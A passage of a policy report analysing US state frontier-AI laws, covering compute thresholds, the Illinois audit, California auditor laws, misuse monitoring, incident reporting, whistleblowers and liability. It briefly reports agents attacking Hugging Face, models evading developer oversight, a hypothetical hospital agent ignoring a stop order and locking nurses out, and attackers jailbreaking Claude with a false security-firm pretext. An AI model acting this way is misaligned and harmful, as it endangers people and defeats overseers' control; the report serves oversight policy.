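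| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with the state's emergency management agency |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives two older figures for New York's law, a threshold of 100 people harmed and a minimum computing cost of $100 million, but the final text contains neither.

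All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations probably wouldn't meet this definition.

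Within these limits, the laws require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The EU's AI Act may not cover these risks. Covering them is useful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal research model.

The laws put no duties on a company that only builds products on someone else's model, such as the hypothetical insurer with its claims assistant. Fine-tuning could have made this less clear, because the insurer's version of a frontier model would also have taken more than 10^26 operations in total. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely settles this by basing its threshold on the computing the company itself used or intends to use. Illinois's wording is less explicit but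 probably leads to the same result.

### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force the longest, so it offers the most experience. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to implementing it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargain in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed.

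So far, the law requires developers to publish their practices but does not require outsiders to test them. Singer and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

They list several choices that will shape how the law works, including which companies it should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. These basic choices were still open after the law had been in force for ten months. For example, the Attorney General can enforce very little if a framework only promises to "consider" test results before a release.

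New York and Illinois copied the structure of SB 53. It is less clear whether the law has made any model safer. Several large developers published safety frameworks before the law required them, so a framework's existence in 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed anything.

The Carnegie guide discloses that some of the people behind it have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One of its writers moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and another moved to Anthropic. A member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI.

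### Whether the computing threshold still works

The three laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and all three count later training toward that total. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms this for SB 53, and the New York and Illinois texts use almost the same words. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on scores for its attempts at tasks, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

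Even so, many leading models may fall below the legal threshold. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Kaplan's totals include later training, as the laws require, those models are not legally frontier models.

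Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but its legal duties to publish transparency reports, apply a safety framework and report incidents cover only models above the threshold. It could lawfully release one of the best models in the world, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, without publishing anything about the model's risks. Anthropic does publish such reports, but a less careful company might not. A company that kept every model below the threshold would not be subject to the Illinois audit.

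California's legislators foresaw part of this problem. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Kaplan's statement shows a different gap, because some of these models were at the frontier and came from one of the largest developers.

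The gap is likely to widen as developers find more efficient ways to train. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 will take 2.5 × 10^25 in January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. The definition also does not mention computing that a different model uses to write training examples. A small model trained on a large model's answers may gain some of the large model's abilities with a much lower official count of operations.

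Outsiders can't easily check which models the laws cover. The laws don't require a transparency report to state a model's training computation, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would cover more of the leading models, but also some much weaker ones. The new threshold would also go out of date in the same way. A better solution would be to keep a computing threshold, which is easy to apply before training ends, and let a state agency add models that perform well on tests of dangerous abilities. The European Commission can already designate models below its own threshold, but the agencies in New York and Illinois can only recommend legislative changes, in annual reports that start in 2028 and 2029.

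### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year from January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply. SB 315 is the first US law to require this of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

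#### Choosing the auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could apparently qualify by using outside specialists, even if none of its partners could test a model. Illinois doesn't license auditors or approve them in advance, so the developer makes the first judgement about who is competent.

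The audit must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" means a detailed rulebook for auditing financial statements. No comparable rulebook exists for auditing frontier models, so the first auditors will have wide discretion.

A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the fee depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would, or free use of the developer's models, which METR accepts. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, and it can switch to a more lenient auditor the following year.

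Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to limit the supply of auditors considerably at first. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. This would also help the auditors, since few of them have done anything similar.

#### Access and its limits

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For example, it can restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

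Some of these precautions are sensible and resemble the controlled environments that RUSI's taskforce proposed. But restrictions on notes could seriously weaken an audit, because an auditor who can't keep a record of the evidence will struggle to defend a conclusion that the developer disputes.

The Act also refers to materials but not to staff interviews or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary to judge whether the developer follows its framework, and a cooperative developer would probably agree. A reluctant developer could hand over its documents but refuse the interviews and tests. The Act gives the auditor no direct way to challenge a refusal, though the auditor could note it in the report.

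#### What the report contains and who sees it

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for complying better;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has named senior people to implement the rules and given them enough authority;
- the people who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have;
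- the auditor's procedures for managing such conflicts;
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

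The Act also gives the Attorney General and the emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions" if they ask for it. This is a serious weakness, because the company under audit initially decides what its regulator can read. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators see the full text in some cases. The Act does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought that officials might sometimes obtain one. Giving officials a clear right to read the full report in a secure room would be better.

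#### The penalties

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the Act. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A developer that doesn't file its annual registration can separately owe $1,000 a day.

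These penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million penalty is 0.015% of revenue, and the EU's maximum of 3% would be 200 times as much. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second assurance level, AAL-2, would cost $1 million or more, so a company could skip its first audit and pay no more in penalties than it saved. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known developer more than the penalty would. Penalties for several violations could also add up, and a company that ignored the law every year would face the higher limit.

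### What a clean Illinois audit would show

The auditor tests compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, risk summaries, the audit itself and the ban on false statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit covers it only indirectly, through the requirement that the developer explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to incidents.

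The framework must cover ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and the security of unreleased weights, but the developer decides what to promise about each one. For example, one company might promise to withhold a model until its filters block 95% of a set of questions about biological weapons, then rush the release when they block only 93%. Another might promise to "take test results into account", find that its filters block 60%, discuss the result at a meeting, and release the model. The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company, even though its product is safer, and might give the second a clean report.

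This gives developers a reason to write vague promises before 2028. The Act offers some protection, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Journalists and researchers could then point out that a company had replaced a specific number with vague wording. But Illinois can't penalise a company for an undemanding framework as long as the framework addresses every required subject.

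The audit could still find serious failures. If Anthropic's framework had promised bioweapon filters for everyone with access to the model, an auditor who examined the contractors' system should have found and reported the 11-month gap. The same applies to the weaknesses outsiders found in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, since the framework has to cover internal use. In both cases, the result would depend on how specific the framework was and how far the auditor looked beyond the documents.

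The assessment of internal controls may be the most valuable part of the audit, because it is a better guide to how a company will behave under pressure than a count of completed forms. Even when every document is in order, an auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch, or learned of the launch only the day before.

A clean Illinois audit would therefore be good evidence that a developer does roughly what it says, but weak evidence that the model is safe, because the Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the thresholds are sensible or whether a skilled attacker could get past the safeguards. Illinois could partly address this by requiring auditors to give an opinion on whether the framework is adequate, clearly separated from their factual findings.

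### State-approved auditors in California

Illinois requires audits but does not approve auditors. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. California plans to approve auditors but will not require frontier developers to use them.

The first, SB 813, creates a category of independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as experts in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria and application requirements. This deadline does not cover designating the auditors, so California might have no verification organisations at the start of 2028.

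Applicants will have to show their qualifications and propose the tests and methods they would use. The agency must consider whether they employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and remain free from control by the companies they assess. They can charge those companies a normal market fee, but not one that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example after misleading reports or security lapses.

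Developers don't have to use these organisations, and under the law, designation criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

California's SB 813 is much weaker than some of its drafts. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a later draft that would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced safety standards" for systems that go well beyond compliance. The legislature dropped the commission and both sets of standards. As a result, California will judge whether auditors are competent but won't set a required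 level of safety for models.

The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers will know which tests are easy to game, and they may be willing to point out weaknesses in each other's methods. But they will also share an interest in criteria that their employers find acceptable.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody will be able to sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California after that date without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the rule doesn't stop an independent researcher from testing a chatbot. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.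 Licensed accountants are exempt from some requirements if they meet certain conditions, and their own state board would investigate complaints about them.

Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company during an audit, or take on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier draft would also have banned them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. Removing that ban was a mistake, because without it an auditor could sign a lenient report and start discussing a job with the company days later.

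Illinois will require its first audits a year before California's register has to open, and possibly before California has designated any verification organisations. A developer could later choose a Californian verification organisation for its Illinois audit, which would give the public some assurance about the auditor's skills, but the Illinois Act does not require this.

Both Californian laws make more sense as preparation for later audit requirements. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Without a register already in place, a sudden requirement would leave developers hiring whoever was available. But few auditors may bother to qualify until a law or a large customer gives developers a reason to hire them.

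Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797, published as the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), required that commission to study whether the state should create a framework for independent verification organisations. The commission had to consider whether risk can be measured, how well existing safeguards work and what a framework would cost. If it favoured creating one, it also had to examine whether a state agency could license the organisations. Its report was due by November 1, 2026, and the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

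The state budgeted $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That is a twelfth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate for a single basic audit. It could pay for a useful survey of what other states are doing, but not for testing any methods.

### Federal orders and voluntary pledges

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

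The order didn't stop the states with the most ambitious plans. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted, and Illinois passed its law with almost no opposition. The order may have had more influence elsewhere. In Virginia, a committee put off several AI bills, and Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored one of them, blamed the order's "chilling effect", according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). This is only modest evidence, because sponsors have a reason to blame others when their bills fail.

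The administration has since become more interested in checking models, but Trump's June 2026 order on testing before release and the September White House accord, which set out four layers of checks, are both voluntary. In December, the accord's six companies promised to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, but this promise is also voluntary.

If the companies keep this promise, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. That would be progress, and it would give the auditors some practice. But there is no deadline for finishing the audits and no definition of a qualified auditor, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that has never tested a model.

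State law may make such pledges harder to break. SB 53 already bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and similar bans take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. If a company falsely announced that an independent auditor had reviewed its safeguards, a state attorney general could sue. The federal pledge has no penalty of its own, so its credibility depends partly on the kind of state law the administration opposes.

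Congress could make outside checks compulsory, but it hasn't done so. Opponents blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill to create an AI Safety Board.

### One federal rule or several state laws

A single federal law would have clear advantages. Developers release the same model across the country, so it makes little sense for the deadline for reporting an incident to depend on the state. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state emergency agency lacks. And qualified auditors are scarce, and under a single law they wouldn't have to write several slightly different reports on one company.

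Newsom, who signed SB 53 and both auditor laws, has also called for national rules. Illinois's SB 315 reflects a similar argument at the state level, preventing cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

The Californian, New York and Illinois laws give opponents of state regulation much less reason to warn of conflicting requirements than AI laws in general do, which cover everything from hiring to health insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a regulatory model, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Latham & Watkins advises that, for more than a year, the Illinois law won't require significant new spending from developers that already comply with the other two. A developer can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest version of each shared rule.

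The best argument for state law is that the alternative so far has been no binding law. Pritzker defended SB 315 by saying the federal government was "unwilling to step in". States can also try different approaches and learn from the results. By 2029, Congress should be able to compare Illinois, which requires audits, with New York, which has nearly the same rules without them. The comparison won't isolate the effect of audits, because the same companies operate in both states, but the published audit reports will at least show whether auditors find things that transparency reports leave out.

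State laws have limits that a federal law could address. A state attorney general may lack the staff to challenge a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a court could strike down a state law for interfering with interstate commerce. None of the three states can order the federal government to share what it learns from its own tests.

Illinois can let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules on incident reports and independent audits if the federal requirements are equivalent or stricter. The voluntary accord wouldn't qualify because it doesn't require an audit. New York has a similar provision, but only for incident reports.

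Congress could use the Illinois condition as a test for any override of state law. A federal law would improve on all three state laws, and could reasonably replace them, if it required audits, adjusted its threshold as training methods improved, and let a regulator read the full report. A law that cancelled the state laws and left only voluntary pledges would remove the country's only audit requirement before the first audit took place.

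## Monitoring and reporting after a model is released

Illinois will require annual audits, but people use models every day, in ways testers can't always foresee. Only real use shows how many people try to misuse a model, which attacks they invent, what other software they combine it with, and how months of conversation affect someone. Very rare failures also tend to appear only after release.

No single party sees both how a released model is used and all the harm it causes. The developer can compare traffic from many customers but often doesn't know who the end users are. The deployer knows its own users but little else. Victims see the harm but may never learn that a language model contributed to it.

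### One case, from flag to fix

Suppose an insurer connects its claims assistant directly to the developer's API, and the developer keeps the text of the conversations for 30 days. A fraudster logs in with a stolen customer account and, over two evenings, asks the assistant for a letter telling policyholders to confirm their bank details, then for a version that sounds like the insurer's real letters, and then for a list of customers with recent claims.

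An automated classifier can flag a sequence of requests that might each pass on their own, but reviewing the flags takes a lot of labor. If a developer handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 involve serious misuse, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will raise about 10,090 flags a day. Fewer than 1% of them will involve serious misuse. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 105 full-time reviewers. The developer therefore has to rank the flags, and a patient fraudster's conversations may never rank high enough for a person to read them.

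In this case, a reviewer reads the conversations and has to decide whether the user is a fraudster or a security manager preparing a staff exercise. The only identifier the developer sees is the insurer's API key, so unless the insurer attaches a code for each user, the reviewer can't tell whether the same person was typing on both evenings.

Suspending the key would cut off every policyholder, so the developer alerts the insurer and lets it lock the one account. The notice should include times and request numbers, which the insurer needs to find the login and check whether the assistant revealed any records. If the insurer does nothing, the developer can still suspend the key.

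The insurer reports the fraud to the police. In the EU, it would normally also have to tell the data protection authority about a leak of personal data within 72 hours. The developer would probably have nothing to report under the American state AI laws, and liability law determines whether it must warn likely victims.

Finally, the insurer removes the assistant's access to other people's claims, and the developer adds the sequence to its classifier's training examples. The insurer's fix is more valuable because it works even if the classifier misses the next attempt.

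### Where the chain breaks

Tracing this case takes several records, which different companies hold.

| Record | Usual holder | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's login and payment details | Deployer | Who was responsible |
| Prompts and answers | Developer, cloud host or deployer, depending on the contract | What the person asked for and received |
| The assistant's database searches and other actions | Deployer | Whether it leaked anything |
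| Model version, instructions and filter settings at the time | Developer and deployer, each in part | Whether a safeguard was missing or failed |
| Flags and reviewers' decisions | Developer or cloud host | When somebody could have acted |

If the insurer rents the model through Amazon's Bedrock service instead, the developer can't read the conversations. Amazon may notice the fraud, but it can't see the same fraudster's requests to the developer's own chatbot. If only the insurer holds the logs, detection depends on whether it has anyone reading them.

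When the developer keeps no text, a warning can still reach the insurer, as in the system OpenAI has previewed for such customers, but OpenAI's reviewers couldn't read the conversation to check whether the warning was right. If the developer keeps text for 30 days, it will have deleted the conversation by the time a victim discovers the fraud two months later. Keeping everything for years would expose many innocent people's conversations, so a better compromise is to keep flagged conversations longer and delete the rest.

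If a fraudster downloads a model's weights and runs them on a rented machine, the developer has no traffic to flag and no account to close. Investigators have to work from whatever records the machine's owner, the email provider and the victims' banks have kept.

### What threat reports disclose

Developers publish reports on some of the misuse they detect. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November 2025, the company described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the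 work. The campaign had about 30 targets, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing and banning accounts, and notified victims and the authorities.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so monitoring accounts individually could easily have missed the operation. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much more dangerous kind of misuse, involving scientists whose work could support biological weapons.

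These cases help other companies recognise the same methods, but they can't show how well monitoring works, because forty networks might be nearly all of those that exist or a tiny share. The developer also chooses which cases to publish, and dramatic ones are good publicity for both its vigilance and its model's abilities. Outsiders largely have to trust the developer's account of who was responsible. Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November report for leaving out the technical traces that would have let them look for the same attackers.

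An auditor with access to the enforcement files could estimate how many abusive accounts the developer missed. Suppose monitoring found 100 abusive accounts, tips from victims and police identified 40, and ten were on both lists. Monitoring would have caught a quarter of the accounts that others reported, which suggests there were about 400 in total. This assumes that the two lists are independent. If both mostly pick up conspicuous crimes, the true total is higher. The public would still learn more from a rough estimate than from another striking story.

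### Who must report an incident

The table compares the reporting rules in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the Illinois Act and the EU's AI Act, with the deadlines from the EU's Code of Practice. "Catastrophic risk" has the narrow meaning shared by the three states.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
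| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises catastrophic risk | Closely matches California | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
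| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having enough facts for a reasonable belief | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
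| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | Deadlines above |

The state definitions leave out most misuse. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a cyberattack or theft directed by a person, however large it is, so the extortion of 17 organisations probably wouldn't count. The main kind of misuse covered is expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction.

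Deployers often hold the best evidence, but these state rules do not require them to report. They can file as members of the public, for example through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The states "may" review these public reports, whereas they must review reports from developers.

The states also require little detail in these reports. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It can amend the report later but doesn't have to explain the cause. Signatories of the EU's Code must send a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident.

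#### A hospital loses control of an agent

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Lyon sends a developer logs from an agent that schedules medication at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027. The agent ignored an order to stop and locked nurses out of the system, and a patient was injured before the nurses regained control. Based on the logs, a loss of control is likely, and the developer's engineers confirm it on Friday. The developer has signed the EU's Code and trained the agent's model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

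New York and Illinois should get a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, before the engineers have finished. Neither state's reporting section requires the injury to occur in the state. California's deadline is February 16 if the developer "discovered" the incident on Monday, or February 20 if it did on Friday. The EU's deadline is 15 days after the developer learned that its model was involved, or ten days if the patient has died. If the agent were still endangering patients, the states' 24-hour rule would also apply.

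Small changes to the facts remove some of these duties. If the developer had used 9 × 10^25 operations, the model would be below the states' threshold but still above the EU's. If an extortionist had ordered the agent to lock the nurses out, the states' rules probably wouldn't apply, but the EU's definition includes indirect harm. If nobody had been hurt, the states would require a report only if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

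By the same reasoning, California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. If a reporting system leaves out most near misses, officials will learn about dangerous behaviour too late. The states should add unauthorised attacks on outside computers to their definitions, even when nobody is hurt.

### What reaches the public

All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws. Under the text on Counsel Stack, California's emergency office must produce an anonymised annual summary from January 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few companies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two publicly identified frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. A summary may have to omit most of its useful detail to hide which company had an incident.

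Public databases record some AI incidents. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database collect cases, mostly from news stories, and the OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find them in the press. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Some of that rise could reflect wider use of AI or more interest from journalists.

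AI incident databases rarely include harms that journalists miss. An English speaker harmed by a famous chatbot is much more likely to appear in them than someone harmed by an obscure product in Tamil. A fake video is easy to recognise as AI-generated, but an insurer's policyholders who receive a fraudulent letter would have no reason to suspect that a model wrote it. Failures that a company quietly fixes also go unrecorded. However, an accusation may get an entry before anyone has established the cause. The databases are useful for finding kinds of failure to test for, but they are a poor guide to how common those failures are or which company is safest.

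### Protection for staff who report risks

Employees may know about a danger long before it causes an incident. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

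California's SB 53 partly closed this gap. It protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and the developer can't use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform the board every quarter. Similar rules apply in Illinois from January 2027.

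Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower section. But the Institute for Law & AI considers the state's general whistleblower law broader than California's in some respects, because it covers contractors and serious danger to even one person.

The Institute finds several weaknesses in SB 53's whistleblower protections. The law leaves out contractors, who often test models by attacking them, and doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation. An employee who expects 49 deaths may not be protected either, because the law's threshold is more than 50. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, because once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

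#### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry. Korbak said the reason for the dismissal, given only verbally, was "the way I communicated with METR". Balesni reported hearing that OpenAI had lost trust in Balesni for talking too much with outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The reason given for Wang's dismissal was access to an executive's email. Wang said this access was left over from earlier work and that the IT department had failed to remove it.

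OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo it shared expressed strong agreement with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

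The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the messages or policies at issue, and the only public evidence for what the researchers say they heard is their own account. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. An independent reviewer would need to read the investigation file and compare how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. Whatever the reason, the researchers say the dismissals have discouraged former colleagues from speaking openly, and outside investigators depend on these employees to tell them which records exist.

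SB 53 might not help Korbak even if the account is accurate. METR isn't on the law's list of protected recipients, although OpenAI had invited it in. SB 53 could have protected Korbak for raising the same concern with a manager if the concern involved a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Legislators should add auditors and invited evaluators to the list. Until they do, a developer and an evaluator could agree in writing, before an inquiry starts, on what staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases.

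## How responsibility for misuse can be divided

Logs and incident reports may show how a criminal used a model, but not who should pay for the damage. The criminal should, but may evade the police or have already spent the money. The victims can then try to recover their losses from the developer or deployer under tort law, which covers compensation for harm that one party causes another.

### Grounds for a claim

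Most claims would rest on negligence, so victims would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. According to Lawfare, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the victims don't need to be its customers. American courts are more reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses than for injuries or damaged property, which is a problem for many victims of fraud.

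Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who injures you by blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. But according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), American courts have generally refused to apply this rule to companies that sell dangerous things for others to use. With guns, for example, they attribute the danger to improper use rather than to the sale.

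The victims could also argue that the model is a defective product. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a manufacturer has to design against reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) adds that a manufacturer generally isn't responsible for misuse or later changes it couldn't reasonably foresee. Courts haven't settled whether a model is a product, and Ramakrishnan points out gaps in product liability that would remain even if it were. If thieves copy the weights from a developer's servers, the developer hasn't sold or distributed anything. If its staff ignore warnings about a suspicious account, the fault is in their work and not in the model's design, but negligence covers both cases.

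Employers are liable for many of their employees' wrongs, but this rule rarely applies to misuse because a fraudster who uses a model doesn't work for its developer or deployer. Some scholars would treat an AI agent like an employee, but that approach is more relevant to malfunctions than to misuse.

A developer and a deployer can decide by contract which of them bears a loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a contract doesn't settle anything for the person harmed, who never signed it.

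### The criminal's free choice

Someone who uses a model to commit fraud could have chosen not to, whatever the developer did or failed to do. Defendants have long argued that another person's choice to commit a crime breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this defence to cases where a user jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards). The developer would have to prove who the user was, that they jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards were good enough. It would struggle to do that if the user was anonymous.

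The defence is also weak when the crime is the risk that the defendant should have guarded against. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida decision that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. By the same reasoning, a developer that leaves out a fraud filter can't treat fraud as unforeseeable. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer should count as knowing about any risk that its internal assessments identified, which may weaken the defence further.

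A developer's responsibility for misuse has to have a limit. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft, even though it could foresee that some students would turn out to be thieves. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that foreseeability helps show that a company owed a duty of care, but finds that it doesn't determine how a court should divide fault among several parties.

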